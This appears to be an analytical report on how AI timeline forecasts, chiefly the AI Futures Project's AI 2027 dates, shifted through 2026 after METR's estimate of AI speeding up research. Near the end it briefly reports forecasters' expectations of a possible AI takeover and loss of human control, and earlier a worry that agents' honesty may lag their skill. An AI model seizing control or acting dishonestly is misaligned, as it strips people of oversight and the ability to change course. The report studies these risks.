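| Anthropic, early warning | Pace of progress | 2 times |
| OpenAI, High | Labour uplift | One extra engineer for every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Pace of progress, or an agent's ability | 5 times for several months, or a superhuman research scientist |

A lab could meet OpenAI's High level well before Anthropic's threshold. An extra engineer for every researcher would at most roughly double research labour, which would multiply output by about 1.4, assuming an elasticity of 1 and unchanged computing power. A lab progressing at twice the usual pace would be past Anthropic's threshold but still far from OpenAI's Critical level. Two companies with equally useful models could therefore describe them quite differently while each following its own rules.

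## How forecasters changed their dates

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, to bring its forecasts forward sharply in November 2026. The group had already pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward twice in 2026. The table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which they thought a milestone had an even chance of being reached.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
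|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Halstead 2027 |

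Only rows for the same milestone are comparable. In the first eight months of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecast dates for the Automated Coder about two years earlier.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. A pause could therefore make every recent date in the table too early without showing that anyone had misjudged the technology.

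### The forecasts behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) placed the automation of coding in 2027 because that was the most likely single year, though the forecasters' medians were later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing of the scenario.

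Lifland and Jurkovic reached their Superhuman Coder dates in two ways. The simpler one extends METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best model had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, and they assumed it would double every 4.5 months. They gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that the doublings would speed up, each taking 10 percent less time than the one before. After *n* doublings, the time elapsed is then

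months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

They expected a speed-up for two reasons. METR had found faster doubling in 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period since 2019, and the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

The table applies both assumptions to the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a Superhuman Coder would need, without allowing for AI speeding up research.

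| Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any length, however long | No limit | No limit | Under 45 months |

Lifland's requirement was 80 times Jurkovic's, but the difference adds only eight months on the accelerating curve, so the choice of curve matters much more than the choice of requirement. The full model also added about four months for making agents fast and cheap enough, and it included a speedup in research from AI along the way. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from the full model.

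Their other method started from the date when RE-Bench would saturate, estimated as 2026 from a fitted curve, and added the time needed to close each remaining gap. This gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Both then moved their final forecasts later to allow for factors the models left out, such as geopolitics.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

FutureSearch's forecasters used the same gap method and roughly accepted the RE-Bench date, but their median forecast was 2033. Schwarz attributes most of the difference to four gaps, which together add 39 months.

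Working without supplied tests added the most time, 14 months. Unforeseen difficulties, chiefly coordination among agents, added another 10 months. Large codebases added 8 months, because FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change might need a new kind of training data, while Lifland and Jurkovic treated it as a longer version of a small change. Cost and speed added 7 months. FutureSearch expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, and the other two had assumed about fiftyfold. Schwarz and his colleagues then added roughly another year for possible government intervention, a war over Taiwan, or labs that stumble or have other priorities.

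The evidence since then supports FutureSearch's largest objection, because agents still do much worse when no program can check their work. It gives less support to FutureSearch's objection about codebases, because closely supervised agents with access to Bun's tests rewrote more than half a million lines in 11 days.

### Errors in the first model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the forecasting model's assumptions and code. One objection was that the accelerating curve goes to infinity after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. Under that curve, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks in March 2025 would still reach any horizon by December 2028. titotal also found that the code did not always match the write-up. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, the curve the forecasters had shown the public was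 not the one in their simulations.

In AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters rejected the charge that the model was bad, but admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". They reported that corrections, some of which came from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the horizon-based median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. They argued that a flawed model combined with judgement is still better than judgement alone. That is reasonable, but a 27-month shift shows that the precision of the original estimate meant little.

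Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed another bug, in how the model estimated AI's help with research on the way to a Superhuman Coder. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. They had meant the speed-up above 1 to grow at a steady rate, so that halfway through

progress = 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.9

The code did not subtract 1 and add it back, so it gave about 3.1. This mistake made the model's median about nine months earlier. A central question in every later revision has been how much AI helps before it can do the whole job.

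### December 2025: three to five years later

The AI Futures Project's new model of December 2025 put full coding automation about three to five years later than its old one. The project said a major reason was that it now expected research to speed up less before coding was fully automated. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, summarised the new forecast as autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

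The new model kept the idea that time horizons can become infinite. A physicist challenged this in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, arguing that any real system is finite and so must have a finite horizon. His example was chess programs, which passed the best humans long ago but still cannot solve infinitely long puzzles. He expected the ordinary exponential trend to continue well past human ability.

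The group's reply rests on what a time horizon compares. Suppose an AI's performance on a task starts at *a*₀ and improves by *a* for every hour it works, and a person's starts at *h*₀ and improves by *h*. If the AI starts ahead but improves more slowly, the person catches up after

time = (*a*₀ − *h*₀) / (*h* − *a*)

As *a* approaches *h*, this time grows without limit. An infinite horizon therefore means only that people never catch up. Both sides accept that real performance eventually levels off. The group noted that users of its model can switch off the acceleration and choose a lower threshold instead.

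The threshold was the more practical difficulty. In this model, Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of about 125 years. Nobody can time a person on tasks that long, so no measurement could have confirmed his estimate.

### April 2026: faster doublings and Opus 4.6

Three months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's improved task set and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one.

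Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. That accounts for roughly a third of the shift in Kokotajlo's date. He based the reduction on his impression of one model rather than a measurement.

The group also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies were standing by predictions even earlier than the group's own. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave these predictions little weight, since many other researchers expect longer timelines. Still, the predictions are some evidence, because if nobody at the companies had thought the milestone was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

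### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

By August the group no longer wanted to depend on horizons, so it added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The one it prefers extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers at the labs work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method applies the growth rate to the uplift minus 1. If that doubles every 5 months, an uplift of 3 becomes 5 after five months and 9 after ten, because the part above 1 goes from 2 to 4 to 8.

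Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, so

months = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

which gives May 2028. The full model, which lets AI speed up its own improvement, gave an earlier date.

The doubling time depends heavily on two Anthropic surveys. The typical answer was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following spring. That implies a doubling about every two months, or about every three and a half months after correcting for how far Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overestimate the gain, but argues that the trend holds unless the bias has grown a lot.

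That argument works only for some kinds of bias. If staff always report twice the true gain above 1, the doubling time is unaffected. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated their total speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Anthropic answers by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7, and because 0.83 is a slowdown, no doubling time can be calculated from the two. The surveys also asked different groups, and the first covered 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users.

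The other new method extends revenue. The leading lab's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

A forecaster then has to guess how much a lab would be earning when it builds an Automated Coder. At 15 points a year, a further tenfold rise would take a year. The group expected growth to slow to five to seven times a year, so the rise would take about 15 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a lab reserves for customers, none of which measures how well the lab's agents can code.

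All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the methods share one model and one person's judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. His 80 percent range was January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, because he allowed much more for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of data. Lifland had made a similar allowance in 2025, and in August 2026 he thought his later date had turned out better than the model's.

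Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 percent instead of the model's 70 percent. He worried, among other things, that agents' honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than their technical skill and come to limit what they could do.

### How AI 2027 compared with events

The group also compares events with its own scenario, AI 2027. In April it estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70 to 90 percent. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

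An average like this can hide slow progress on the measure that matters most. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one objection was that, by the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. The average looked better mainly because of benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. In August the group acknowledged that the speed-up was far behind the other measures, and said this was partly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

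### November 2026: from METR's report to 2027

METR's report reversed this assessment. Lifland and colleagues write that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of AI 2027. They start from the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that follows from METR's doubled pace and 80 percent share.

They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
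|---|---|
| Extend research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI automates each research task | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

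The taste method assumes no further acceleration. Its 2027 date depends only on the recent pace continuing, whether or not AI caused the speed-up. The method based on index points gives July if AI made no real difference a year earlier, and December if staff reports of their uplift are accurate. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, assuming that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

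The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations with different inputs. The group kept only the runs in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Those runs typically reach the milestone by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because rising from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower growth than in a typical run that met the November condition alone.

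All the authors concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they doubted that companies could make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe by then.

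### Why the August forecast missed

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, implied less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. If algorithms improve *g* times as fast as they would without AI,

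pace = 0.5 + 0.5*g*

A pace of 1.7 requires *g* to be 2.4. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, a *g* of 2.4 takes about 5.8 times the labour (2.4²). Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 in November, reaching 5.8 in about July 2027. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

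They looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion and describe the analysis as highly preliminary. Two results suggest possible sources of the mistake. In the runs that match METR's figure, AI typically already has the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, so agents may be helping to choose experiments as well as write code. The analysis also implies that each point on the capability index has recently added a larger proportional speed-up than the one before.

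The December 2025 revision corrected a model that had overestimated how much AI would help before full automation. If METR is right, the revision went too far and underestimated that help.

### How much depends on METR's figures

Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the largest single reason they changed their forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. The 1.7 is sensitive to both of METR's inputs.

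| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |

The pace of 1.3 would not surprise METR, and at that pace the speed-up from AI is about what some forecasters had already expected. thezvi reports that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Readers without the full report cannot easily tell which row is right.

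Filtering the simulations keeps only the small share of runs that were extreme under the model, then relies on the same model to predict how those runs continue. If the model was wrong because of its structure, the remaining runs may match November for the wrong reasons and forecast February poorly.

The six methods are less independent than their agreement suggests, since most of them use either METR's findings or Anthropic's own data. The labour-uplift method gives the latest date, even though it relies on staff reports of uplift, which tend to be too high.

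Naam challenges the approach with data from other companies. He argues that influential forecasts imply that by 2027 agents will complete tasks that take people years, while OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work has grown far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This is a strong objection to forecasts that extend time horizons, including the group's own from April 2026, but a weaker one to the November dates, which mostly extend other measures. Naam's evidence also excludes Anthropic, because it has not published comparable data.

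Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50 percent horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Its author does not see this gap widening rapidly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, he puts horizons at around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected about 4 times, and took the higher figure as a reason to expect faster progress. With differences this large, any forecast based on a single horizon depends heavily on which tasks it uses.

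### What other forecasters are dating

Forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting dates for different events. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in his newsletter thezvi. He distinguishes between when a capable system arrives, when it affects the world, and when people can no longer change course.

| Forecaster | What the forecast concerns | Forecast |
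|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland | Loss of human control over the future | Worried it could happen within 3–12 months |
| Christiano | Possible takeover by AI | Within 6–12 months |
| Greenblatt | AI's effect on the pace of research in 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman Coder | 2033 (April 2025 median) |

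Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters were right to shorten their timelines, but that some now treat 2027 as the expected case when it is only a serious possibility. He also finds the size of the reaction odd, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar acceleration for months. He advises planning for both outcomes, since small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

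According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. A forecaster could expect a takeover without expecting AI to automate research, or the reverse.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", a term from an essay by Amodei, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to test and argues that it is unlikely to come true, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

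The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made forecasts that are easier to score. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these and other forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. Superforecasters (skilled general forecasters) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

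Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, also underestimated progress. He forecast that AI would score 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, though not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, which fits Amodei's forecast about code. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion.

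Todd's findings are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue. They are weaker evidence of when AI will be able to run research by itself, because forecasters disagree about the gap between benchmark scores and real research. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on overall employment or economic output by now.
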